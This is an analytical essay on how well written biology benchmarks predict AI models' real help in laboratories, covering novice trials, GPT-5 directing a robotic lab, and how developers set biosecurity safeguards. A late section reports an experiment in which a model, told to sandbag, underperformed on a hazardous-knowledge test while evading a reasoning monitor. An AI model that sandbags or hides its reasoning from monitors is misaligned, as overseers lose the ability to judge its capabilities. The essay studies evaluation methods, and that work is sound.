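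Olvera's historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult whose members included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult released what it believed was a deadly agent from a rooftop, and nobody was harmed. She attributes the failure to a series of practical misjudgements by specialists who had no experience of the particular steps.

A reader who has worked with DNA replied in the comments that most of this work needs only basic coordination, and that the cult was freakishly incompetent. The example is also less about manual skill than it first appears, because recognising that one step has gone wrong before starting the next takes judgement, and an expert can put many such judgements into words. If a model can do the same, we can learn little from the cult's failure about what a similar group could do with the model's help.

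Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND take the opposite view. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, they want people to stop presuming that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. They propose breaking tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities and asking which ones a model could explain. Their example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian extremist without scientific training who taught himself from online sources to build a bomb. His notes show that, besides following instructions, he had to choose between alternatives and solve a series of unexpected problems.

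Brent and McKelvey assert that this work was more complex than handling cells and animal viruses in a laboratory. Their argument depends heavily on that doubtful comparison. Living material causes problems that chemicals do not; as Olvera points out, a single stray bacterium can multiply and overwhelm a culture within hours. Breivik did all this by 2011, before modern chatbots existed, so his case shows at most that a persistent person can get further with the internet alone than many people assume, not that a model would have taken him further.

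Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In RAND's usage, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody can express it, so one side can point to all the knowledge that models can now explain, and the other to the knowledge that is still tacit. Revill and Jefferson (2023) take a middle position, arguing that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

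The trial is better evidence than either historical case because it counted failures as well as successes. Olvera uses pipetting to show how hard even basic technique can be. So few participants met the required accuracy at first that the team relaxed the conditions for moving on to other tasks on the second day. By the end, about 80% of each group had met the original standard without a teacher. That fits SecureBio's estimate that people can learn such techniques in weeks without supervision, although the participants measured out dye, which is far more forgiving than a fragile biological sample.

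The cell culture results are harder to explain if tacit knowledge is the barrier. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at this task, and people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Active Site says that models showed signs of modestly helping with tasks that involve tacit knowledge. The models thus seem to have helped with a task that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, but brought no visible benefit in cloning, which includes a puzzle that a computer could solve. If lack of hand skill were the main reason that models did so little for novices, the models should have helped with cloning rather than cell culture.

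Olvera nevertheless cites the trial to support her argument in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that help with a few steps changes little when many difficult ones remain. The arithmetic supports her, and the trial did find low success rates. But it doesn't show that poor hand skill caused them, because among people who started the cloning task and failed, bad designs outnumbered good ones by 31 to 17.

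The recount does not show that hand skill hardly matters, either. Most people with a workable cloning design still failed. Fewer than one participant in five succeeded at virus production or RNA measurement, and the recount of the cloning task does not explain those results. Romero-Severson and colleagues start from the premise that skill rather than knowledge is often the main barrier for untrained people. That may well be true of work harder than the trial's tasks, which participants did with low-risk materials in a fully equipped laboratory. But because of the recount, the low success rate in cloning cannot be used to measure how much a lack of hand skill held people back.

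### High-scoring models and a puzzle on a screen

A lack of hand skill cannot explain why 27 people used the wrong fragments, although people often attribute the gap between benchmark scores and bench results to written tests leaving out that skill. Active Site had chosen the models partly for their high scores on the Cloning Scenarios. Yet after up to eight weeks and unlimited attempts, fewer than half of the people who started the task ended with a workable design.

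The difference probably arises because a benchmark question includes the necessary information and covers only one narrow part of a project. In the trial, participants had to realise that the model needed the sequences and supply them. The model then had to compare long sequences exactly and get the design right for both constructs.

A written test could have revealed much of this weakness. The transcripts would be good material for one because they contain beginners' real questions, including the vague wording and missing attachments. A computer could check the answers for the design step, since the sequences determine which fragments fit together. The test should give a model credit for asking to see the sequences when a user has left them out. On most written benchmarks, asking for more information earns no more credit than a wrong guess, but a novice who receives a confident wrong guess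 may spend a week at the bench before discovering the error.

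## Experiments designed by models and run by robots or technicians

In some experiments, a robot or a trained scientist carries out a model's design directly, so the result doesn't depend on a beginner asking the right question, judging the answer or handling the samples. Written scores are therefore most likely to predict success at the bench in these experiments, if they predict it at all.

### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

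One such project connected OpenAI's model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the system cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Scientists break cells open, collect the extract that contains the protein-making machinery, and add DNA and other ingredients. Good proportions are hard to find because the ingredients affect one another. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much there is from the brightness.

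Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop with four stages.

1. GPT-5 writes a file that specifies what goes into each well of a plastic plate with 384 tiny wells.
2. A program checks that the layout is valid, that the controls and repeats are there, and that the laboratory has the ingredients in the volumes requested.
3. Ginkgo's software turns the file into instructions for the robots, which mix the ingredients, usually leave them for 20 hours, and measure the brightness.
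4. The results go back to GPT-5, which analyses them, writes a notebook entry and designs the next plates.

Each plate tested 78 recipes four times. In six months the laboratory ran more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes. GPT-5 designed 480 of those plates, covering about 29,500 recipes, over six rounds. The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with the previous record of $698 set by bioengineer Michael Jewett's laboratory. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

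### The model's share and the humans' share

In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty says that people chose the problem, the measure of success and the limits on GPT-5's work. Ginkgo's staff also wrote the robots' procedures, prepared and loaded the materials, and improved the process. In the first round, for example, GPT-5's notebook entries included criticism of how much results varied between repeats of the same recipe, sometimes by more than 40%. Staff tested the ingredients by hand, found that some were not staying dissolved or were hard to dispense accurately, and changed the solutions. The typical variation fell to 17%.

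| Round | Plates | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | No examples or earlier data | Starting point |
| 2 | 32 | Results of round 1 | Cheaper, similar yield |
| 3 | 64 | Some of the ingredients GPT-5 had asked for | Cheaper, higher yield |
| 4 | 48 | Internet, a computer, Jewett's paper, more detailed data, better DNA and better cell extract | Large improvement in cost and yield |
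| 5 | 62 | Results of round 4 | Further improvement in both |
| 6 | 128 | A new way of selecting designs | Similar cost per litre, higher yield |

The large improvement in round 4 came after at least six changes made at once, two of which had nothing to do with the model. The results therefore don't separate the effects of better materials, Jewett's paper and GPT-5's reasoning.

The published costs allow a rough estimate of how much the fixed set-up contributed. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of Jewett's recipe. His recipe was 30% cell extract, whereas Ginkgo's standard set-up used 25% in every reaction and about 40% less DNA. GPT-5 apparently could not change those amounts. If the yield had stayed the same, they alone would have reduced the cost from $698 to about $560 per gram, roughly half of the total saving. Using less extract and DNA might be expected to lower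 the yield, but it rose by 27%. GPT-5's recipes and the better materials both contributed to that increase.

The best evidence for GPT-5's own contribution is that before round 4, without internet access, it proposed replacing one group of expensive ingredients with cheaper precursors, the same change that was central to Jewett's record. His paper appeared six days before GPT-5's release, so the model can hardly have learned the idea from it in training. Still, according to Buntz, Jewett considers the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own and says it is hard to know how much his laboratory's published work helped.

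Smith and colleagues did not test a weaker model or an ordinary optimisation program with the same robots, so it is unclear whether either would have found a similar recipe after 29,500 attempts. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 can direct this kind of search, but weak evidence of how much its knowledge of biology mattered.

The achievement is also narrow. When the team used one of the best recipes to make twelve other proteins, only six reached a level visible in a standard laboratory test. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* notes that the results come from one protein and one production system. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Ginkgo Bioworks, which sells the improved mixture, announced it.

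### From small wells to test tubes

The record of $422 came from reactions that people mixed by hand in small tubes, using the most promising recipes. More oxygen reaches the reaction in these tubes than in the robots' plates, and yields are much higher. Jewett's laboratory had used the same kind of tube, but the $698 figure comes from its publication, so the two recipes were not tested side by side.

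The plates and tubes ranked the six best recipes quite differently.

| Cost per gram in tubes | Yield in tubes (grams per litre) | Yield in the robots' plates (grams per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| $425 | 3.01 | 0.33 |
| $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |
| $446 | 2.92 | 0.49 |
| $466 | 2.77 | 0.78 |
| $470 | 2.75 | 0.53 |

The recipe that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in plates, and the best recipe in plates ranked fifth in tubes. Some of this mismatch is probably chance, because the plate measurements varied widely and all six recipes were already among the best of thousands. But if a real experiment in a smaller container poorly predicts which of six good recipes will do best in a tube, a written test is unlikely to predict it better.

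### Grading the designs before running them

The Ginkgo study also contains a small, direct test of whether written grades predict bench results. In the first three rounds, a second model acting as a senior scientist criticised each plate design and the reasoning behind it, and Smith and colleagues used its scores to choose which designs to run. In rounds 4 and 5, they ignored the scores and chose at random among the valid designs.

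The scores were not obviously useful. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling when nobody used the scores. Yields jumped in round 6, when the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric that human experts had written, but that round also had twice as many plates as the one before and all the earlier data to draw on.

This is a weak test, and the team says it did not settle the question. Each score covered a whole plate, so a badly reasoned design could still include one excellent recipe among its 78. The designs with the worst scores may also never have reached the robots. Even so, the grader had the same kind of information as a written benchmark's grader, and there is no sign that the better experiments scored higher.

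Automatic checks were more clearly useful. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 had tried to change a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients. In the other, it had converted units incorrectly, so every well received two sugars and none of the other ingredients it had chosen. The error rate was low partly because the checks had already removed some flawed designs. The team had asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed, because some would fail the checks. GPT-5's own rate of serious flaws must therefore have been higher than two in 480.

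### A cloning method improved 79-fold

In the second study, human scientists did the lab work instead of robots. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 had to make a common cloning procedure more efficient, using harmless DNA. Each bacterium that takes up the joined DNA can grow into a visible colony.

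GPT-5 proposed changes, scientists carried them out and reported the number of colonies, and GPT-5 used the best results to propose more. The prompts were the same in every round, and the scientists gave no advice beyond answering clarifying questions. For the same amount of DNA, the final method produced 79 times as many correct clones as the baseline.

The baseline was a commercial kit used in the standard way, not the best that a specialist could achieve. Most of the gain came from the simpler of two changes, a different way of preparing the bacteria, which improved efficiency 36-fold. GPT-5 had proposed it in a single round, without feedback from earlier attempts, and researchers had previously reported a similar idea applied at an earlier stage. The other change, a new way of joining the DNA, improved efficiency 2.6-fold.

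The smaller improvement is more interesting scientifically because it depends on two added proteins, and adding either alone made the procedure worse than the kit. A person who tested one ingredient at a time would have rejected both. But OpenAI does not expect the new joining method to replace the simpler kit for most purposes.

GPT-5 made 57 proposals, 44 for joining the DNA and 13 for getting it into the bacteria. The final method combines two of them. OpenAI does not say how many of the other 55 failed or did worse than the kit, so the study gives no success rate for individual proposals.

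The scientists tested each proposal only once at first, which makes lucky results likely. Suppose that a useless change has a 5% chance of looking twice as good as the kit because of random variation. Among 44 useless changes, the chance that at least one looks that good is

$$1 - 0.95^{44} \approx 0.90$$

or about 90%. When the scientists retested the eight best joining methods, many showed smaller effects than before. The improvements in the final method are not flukes of this kind, because each held up in three independent experiments.

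A search like this needs only one or two good ideas, as long as someone has the resources to test the rest. The colony counts showed which ideas worked. The scientists could also carry out unfamiliar steps correctly, so a bad result usually meant a bad idea. As in BioPlanner's single laboratory run, they may also have corrected small faults in the instructions.

A robot then carried out the standard method and the best new method from the first round, and people did the same. The new method was 2.39 times as efficient as the standard one with people and 2.13 times as efficient with the robot. With either method, though, the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as people did. OpenAI suggests that the causes include imprecise liquid handling, temperature control and the finer points of how people handle cells. The comparison is a rare measurement of what manual skill contributes,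 which here had a large effect on yield but little on which method looked better.

### BioMARS 2.0: protocols graded but not run

A system that both writes protocols and controls a robotic laboratory could be used to test whether the grades given to written protocols predict their results in the laboratory. Qiu, Huang and colleagues built such a system (*BioMARS 2.0*, 2026). They graded the protocols it wrote and ran experiments with its robots, but report no laboratory results for any of the graded protocols.

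The written part had 47 tasks, and four models each wrote two protocols per task. They wrote one with the BioMARS system, which searches the literature and plans the steps before writing, and the other with a standard tool for searching and writing. Experts reviewed and confirmed the scores for all 376 protocols.

| Model | Standard tool | BioMARS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 76.5 | 90.1 |
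| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.0 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 78.4 | 94.7 |

BioMARS clearly improved the scores, but they mostly measure how completely and accurately a protocol reproduces a published method. The rubric deducts at most four of the 30 accuracy points for a single inaccuracy. A yoghurt protocol that adds the live yoghurt to boiling milk, which would kill the bacteria, could therefore still score well above 90 out of 100.

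Qiu and colleagues also tested how well two of the models could translate written steps into the 13 kinds of action the robots can perform. They selected 119 steps, partly because the robots could carry them out, and the models scored 86 and 84 out of 100. In one example, DeepSeek correctly had the robot remove the old nutrient liquid from a dish, add fresh liquid and return the dish to the incubator, but it named the wrong liquid. The score reflects three correct actions and one wrong detail, even though that detail would have given the cells the wrong nutrients.

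The robots grew retinal organoids, tiny clusters of cells that imitate the developing retina. In each of three rounds, a model chose ten combinations of six settings, such as the starting number of cells. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average result rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.75 in the second and 0.92 in the third.

A conventional optimisation program also tested ten combinations per round, and the model's average score was higher in the second and third rounds. The study includes the kind of comparison that the Ginkgo study lacks, but ran each method only once. Its score measures how closely photographs of the clusters resemble photographs of successful ones, not whether the tissue works like a retina.

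The rise from 0.44 to 0.92 is evidence that a model can adjust a procedure when it gets feedback. It doesn't show whether a protocol that scores 95 points works more often than one that scores 75, because the robots followed the same basic procedure throughout and only the settings changed.

### What robots still get wrong

Ginkgo's machines dispense liquid into plates that are always in the same place. Robots that have to find and move ordinary laboratory equipment are much less reliable. *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In a simulated laboratory, the model always succeeded in pressing a button, but it picked up an object in only 49% of attempts and poured a liquid successfully in 43%. It typically failed by letting go of a container too early or tilting it at the wrong angle.

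The team tested a real robot arm on four simple tasks: shaking a liquid, pouring it, using a magnetic stirrer, and putting a funnel in place and removing it. The average success rate was 86.5% when the objects were in familiar positions on a clear bench, and 74% when the positions were unfamiliar and other objects were in the way. If each task succeeded or failed independently, the arm would complete ten in a row about 23% of the time under the first conditions and 5% under the second.

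*AutoBio* (Lan, 2026) reports significant gaps in precise handling, visual reasoning and following instructions when similar models control robots in a simulated biology laboratory. Other failures are hard for any robot to notice. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, mixed-up samples, gradual drift and failures that raise no alarm.

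In *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm improved its pouring through practice and feedback, starting with 40 attempts at pouring 20 grams of water. In later tests with water, sugar solution and olive oil, 41 of 43 pours were within 0.2 grams of the target. The system stores what it has learned as settings and written notes, without retraining the underlying model. Accurate pouring is tacit knowledge in people, but part of this robot's skill is a few copyable numbers that control how fast its wrist turns and when it stops.

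The same arm also had to bring a solution to a chosen acidity, and three models each controlled it in four ways. All three failed when they had to choose actions directly, without the reasoning and feedback that the other methods used. With feedback, all three succeeded in every version of the task, although each combination had only one run. A safety program blocked actions that made no sense, such as reaching for the acidity meter while still holding a test tube. It blocked 15 proposals from one model, Qwen3.5, in a single successful run. These blocked proposals only slowed the run, but a written test would probably have counted many of them as failures.

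### How these laboratories differ from a novice's

The automated laboratories supply most of what the novices in the Active Site trial lacked. Experts write the prompts, so the model gets the ingredient list, the measurements and a precise goal. A design goes to the bench if it passes the checks, so nobody has to decide whether to believe the model's answer. The equipment is already set up and working.

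The model also has far fewer ways to go wrong than a novice does. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 could only specify the contents of a plate, and staff had already written the procedure for turning that design into an experiment. BioMARS is limited to 13 kinds of action, and the LabEvolver arm to 11. A novice can use any tube, set any machine to any temperature, or leave a sample on the bench too long, with no software to prevent it.

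The largest difference between the Ginkgo experiments and the Active Site trial is the number of attempts. Suppose one recipe in 1,000 would beat the record for cheap protein. You would expect about 30 record-breakers among 29,500 recipes, but someone who can try only three has a 0.3% chance of finding one. Participants who succeeded at cell culture in the Active Site trial typically needed three or four attempts, each taking days. At Ginkgo, an attempt used a drop of liquid and ran alongside thousands of others. With that many attempts, a model can do very well even if its advice is usually mediocre, but a novice who follows the same advice will usually get a mediocre result.

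The tasks also suited the machines. Brightness, colony counts and acidity can all be measured or counted, and they improve gradually, so they show whether the model is getting closer. A beginner whose DNA construct doesn't work often has no such signal, because the failed construct is a tube of clear liquid that looks the same as a successful one.

For these reasons, the automated studies are poor evidence of how much a model could help a beginner. They are better evidence of what a well-equipped laboratory could do with a model, and they weaken the claim that models can only repeat published methods. But they don't show that the model could have worked without the laboratory's staff, who kept finding and fixing physical problems that it could only report.

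### Do scores and bench results rise together?

None of these studies reports scores on a written laboratory benchmark alongside bench results for several models. The Ginkgo and cloning studies used only GPT-5. BioMARS reports grades for protocols written by four models, but no experiments based on those protocols.

Wang and colleagues come a little closer to testing whether a text score predicts physical success. They tested several models on a text-based game about household chores and three models on the robot arm. But the game has nothing to do with laboratory protocols, and the physical results hardly differed between models. All three failed without feedback and succeeded with it, so there was no difference in success that a game score could have predicted.

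Ren and colleagues tested two of the same robot-control models, LabVLA and a rival called π0.5, both in simulation and on a real arm. Simulated tasks, like written benchmarks, serve as a cheap substitute for physical lab tests.

| Average success rate | LabVLA | π0.5 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar conditions | 71.1% | 52.4% | 18.7 |
| Simulation, altered conditions | 70.0% | 52.1% | 17.9 |
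| Real arm, familiar positions, clear bench | 86.5% | 85.0% | 1.5 |
| Real arm, new positions, cluttered bench | 74.0% | 71.5% | 2.5 |

LabVLA was far ahead in simulation, but on the real arm the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The real tasks differed from the simulated ones, and the team recorded 50 demonstrations of each real task, which may have narrowed the gap between the models. A comparison of two models can't establish a general rule, but it is a useful warning that a large lead in simulated laboratory work can almost disappear on real equipment.

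A more complete comparison needs written grades and physical results for the same protocols. Jiang (2026) describes a framework that could supply both, built around an automated system called ProtoPilot. The framework includes 294 tasks based on 98 trusted protocols, rubrics from laboratory experts, checks on whether the equipment can carry out the instructions, and real experiments. Researchers could run protocols from several models through all of these stages to see whether the ones that experts rated highly worked more often.

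BioMARS could provide a similar test with existing protocols. Its team could pick the tasks its robots can handle, run the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring protocol for each after a safety review, and count how many of each kind work.

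## How developers use the scores in deciding on safeguards

AI companies have to decide on safeguards each time they release a model, so they can't wait for a comparison of written grades and physical results. For biology, they rely partly on written laboratory tests and publish many of the scores in model cards, which some call system cards.

### OpenAI's four tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classifies a model as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. The next level, "Critical", includes helping experts develop something new and highly dangerous. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices struggle mainly with laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It therefore uses four written tests of those skills and compares each score with a threshold taken from experts.

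| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score that beats four experts out of five. For the tacit knowledge test, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

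OpenAI made its version of ProtocolQA by removing the answer options from 108 of FutureHouse's questions. In the yoghurt example, the model would have to write that the milk should cool before the live yoghurt goes in. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test to set the threshold.

TroubleshootingBench is OpenAI's attempt to test models on less obvious errors in protocols they can't have read online. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used, and considerably changed several steps of any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions for each protocol, each introducing a realistic mistake in carrying it out and describing the failed result. Other experts reviewed the questions.

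A kitchen equivalent would be a baker's own sponge cake recipe that calls for folding the flour gently into whisked eggs. In the question, an electric mixer beats the flour in, and the cake comes out flat. Finding the mistake requires knowing that beating knocks out the air that makes the cake rise, and the model can't find it by recalling the original recipe.

Handling mistakes are closer to tacit knowledge than missing lines in a protocol are. But the question writers still put them in deliberately, and OpenAI describes no experiments to confirm that each mistake causes the failure in the question. Only 12 experts took the test, so the threshold lies near the third-best score, and replacing one or two of them could have moved it by several points.

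GPT-6 Astra passes three of the four thresholds once refusals count as correct. OpenAI concludes that it should treat the model as High as a precaution, but says laboratory studies of uplift "may ultimately change this conclusion". It is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench and the tacit knowledge test because models may have saturated them. Saturation seems an odd reason to retire TroubleshootingBench, where GPT-6 Astra earned less than half the marks, although another score above the threshold would no longer affect the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still used all four tests in late October.

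### What other developers report

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes tests of Claude Opus 4 that included parts of LAB-Bench and a multimodal virology test. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people who have basic technical training, so it released the model under stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had capabilities relevant to known biological and chemical weapons but not to novel ones, and again applied ASL-3 safeguards.

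Anthropic does not base its decisions about safeguards on any single test score. The policy it adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card.

In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published biological risk evaluations from xAI. The company now reports several, including the Virology Capabilities Test and an open-ended ProtocolQA. Meta has published BioLP-bench scores below those of graduate students. Benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk evaluations in Ho and Berg's count, but Google has disclosed less about its results. The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google gave a brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro and withheld many of the findings.

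The Virology Capabilities Test comes closest to a common standard. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks such scores, lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 on its page *Biological weapons development*. The page also quotes Anthropic's statement that major companies share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Even scores on tests with the same name may not be comparable. Grok 4.6's 79.6% on open-ended ProtocolQA corresponds to 86 correct answers out of 108, so xAI probably used the same number of questions as OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%. The two models are only 4 to 12 points apart on the virology test, depending on how refusals are counted, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain the 38-point gap on ProtocolQA. It is more likely that the companies mark the answers differently or give the models different instructions. Grok 4.6's score is well above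 OpenAI's threshold of 54%, while GPT-6 Astra's is below it.

### Why high and low scores are not equally informative

METR notes that until recently, companies could use models' below-expert scores to help rule out risks. Above-expert scores don't establish a risk in the same way, because a successful experiment takes more than a right answer.

Suppose you think there is an even chance that a model can help novices substantially. Models that can help score above the experts 95% of the time. Models that can't help do so 60% of the time, because answering questions is easier than getting a novice to succeed. After a low score, the probability that the model can help is

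$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.40} \approx 11\%$$

and after a high score it is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.60} \approx 61\%$$

With these invented figures, a low score nearly rules out that the model is capable, while a high score raises the probability that it is only from 50% to 61%. The same asymmetry will appear whenever capable models almost always score high and many less capable models do too.

Once models passed the expert baselines, the tests therefore no longer offered reassurance, but they didn't prove that the models were dangerous either, and companies responded with caution. Anthropic explained its decision on Claude Opus 4 by saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, while acknowledging in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it lacked "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to novices. By July 2026,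 OpenAI was treating even Luna, the cheapest of three new models, as High in biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

This seems reasonable when the possible harm is severe and the safeguards are tolerable. It also means that a company may add safeguards only because it no longer has evidence that its model can't help with physical lab work, so the decision to add them is not evidence that the model can help.

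OpenAI still uses low scores for reassurance at the Critical level. In one of its four tests at that level, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect the protein's function, and its predictions are compared with unpublished laboratory measurements. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 out of a possible 1, below the threshold of 0.60. It also missed the thresholds on the other three tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. OpenAI set the thresholds partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. If models pass these tests too, OpenAI will no longer be able to use them for reassurance.

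### Could a model score low and still help?

A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer the questions. In tests by SecureBio, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some sets. Someone who bypassed the safeguards would have access to a much more capable model than the raw score suggests.

Evaluators correct for refusals in different ways. If a model gets $c$ of $N$ questions right and refuses $r$, then

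$$\text{raw} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \text{OpenAI's upper bound} = \frac{c + r}{N}, \qquad \text{SecureBio's score} = \frac{c}{N - r}$$

GPT-6 Astra's results on the 60 tacit knowledge questions are consistent with 38 right answers and 16 refusals. Its score is 63% if refusals count as wrong, 90% if they count as right, and 86% if they are excluded. Only the first of these is below the 80% threshold.

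A later release shows how much of the model's ability had gone unmeasured because of refusals. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), a press report, describes GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to approved organisations. It is the same trained model as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. It scored 78.3% on the tacit knowledge test, or 85.0% with refusals counted as correct. These figures match 47 right answers and four refusals, so the model answered 12 more questions than before and got nine more right.

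The raw score clearly understated what the model knew, and OpenAI's upper bound overstated it a little. If GPT-Rosalind-6 would have answered three of its four remaining questions correctly, its true score is about 83%, just above the threshold. One more correct answer would have been enough to pass even without an adjustment.

A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do this on WMDP, the test of hazardous textbook knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had got wrong on purpose. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

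That experiment doesn't show that models sandbag without instructions, but it makes small drops in scores harder to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's newest models did slightly worse than their predecessor on the High-level biology tests. He worries about sandbagging but doesn't claim that it caused the drop. OpenAI still treats both models as High.

In the earlier example, if refusals, sandbagging or a poor set-up made 30% of helpful models score low, a low score would reduce the probability that a model can help only from 50% to 43%.

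A more basic problem with using experts as the standard is that a novice with no virologist to ask doesn't need a model that is better than one. On the virology questions, novices with only the internet scored about 5%, and experts scored 22%. A model that scored 15% would be well below the experts but have three times the novices' score, so its advice might be useful to them. Novices may also benefit from basic explanations that expert-level tests don't include. A low score is therefore most reassuring when the model does no better than novices with a search engine, and when its evaluators have ruled out refusals and poor elicitation as causes of the low score.

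Low scores are also weaker evidence that a model can't help users who can easily test many suggestions. The automated laboratories needed only a few good ideas among many, and a model could supply those even if it failed most benchmark questions.

### Are these the right tests?

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight AI companies and concluded that they do not provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They point to the gap between benchmarks and real work, and they object that companies say too little about their other evaluations for outsiders to interpret them.

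Ho and Berg give the example of a trial of Claude Opus 4 in which people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was apparently a fivefold improvement, which would require a score of 125%. That could make sense if the maximum was above 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the scale. Ho and Berg also point out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions.

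They also argue that the evaluations don't resolve the doubts of the strongest sceptics, who think the main obstacles are hand skill and access to a working laboratory. Existing evaluations barely cover laboratory access, if at all. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) goes further, urging policymakers not to rely on or mandate assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigorous methods.

Ho and Berg still think Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards. This is consistent with their critique, since the evaluations can fail to rule out a risk without showing that it is real. The critique is a good argument against treating a high score as proof, but it gives little reason to drop the tests.

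Written tests are still worth keeping because they are fast and repeatable. OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models on the same day, and no one could run an eight-week trial of each before release. The discrepancy on ProtocolQA weakens comparisons between companies, but not comparisons between models that one company tests in the same way. Outside testers help with comparisons between companies, although they make mistakes too. According to Infobae, OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's scores for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model had used web search and the models in the comparison had not.

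Developers can also make the tests better predictors. OpenAI is retiring a DNA design test that scored answers against another model's predictions, because higher scores might not mean better results in the laboratory. The same doubt applies to troubleshooting tests whose answer keys rest on expert opinion. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer OpenAI test that avoids this problem by using laboratory results as the answers. The model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, and OpenAI compares its estimates with 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The test still doesn't involve a user or any physical handling.

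### Physical trials twice a year

METR's proposal to check benchmarks against physical trials about twice a year comes from Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial. If models proved more helpful than expected in a trial, companies could strengthen the safeguards on models already in use.

The proposal depends on the developer being able to tighten safeguards after release. A company that controls access to its model can do so a few months later, and Righetti thinks the extra risk may be tolerable in the meantime if misuse is unlikely. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't tighten the safeguards on their copies, so the trial would have to come first, or the developer would need other evidence strong enough to justify a permanent decision.

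Cost is less of an obstacle to running physical lab trials than you might expect. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti puts the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. He also argues that benchmarks become less valuable as models beat the experts, often within months. LAB-Bench was replaced by its makers after about 19 months, so it cost about $1.8 million per year of use, roughly the price of one trial. This comparison somewhat favors the trial, because LAB-Bench produced scores for dozens of models in that time.

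Two trials a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool the money or government institutes could run the trials. He thinks the main constraint is skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a large operation.

Adding models to a trial may be harder than he implies, even if most of the costs are fixed. The Active Site trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and splitting the same participants among three groups would have made it even less sensitive. To learn whether a higher-scoring model helps more, researchers would need more participants, or tasks that more people can complete.

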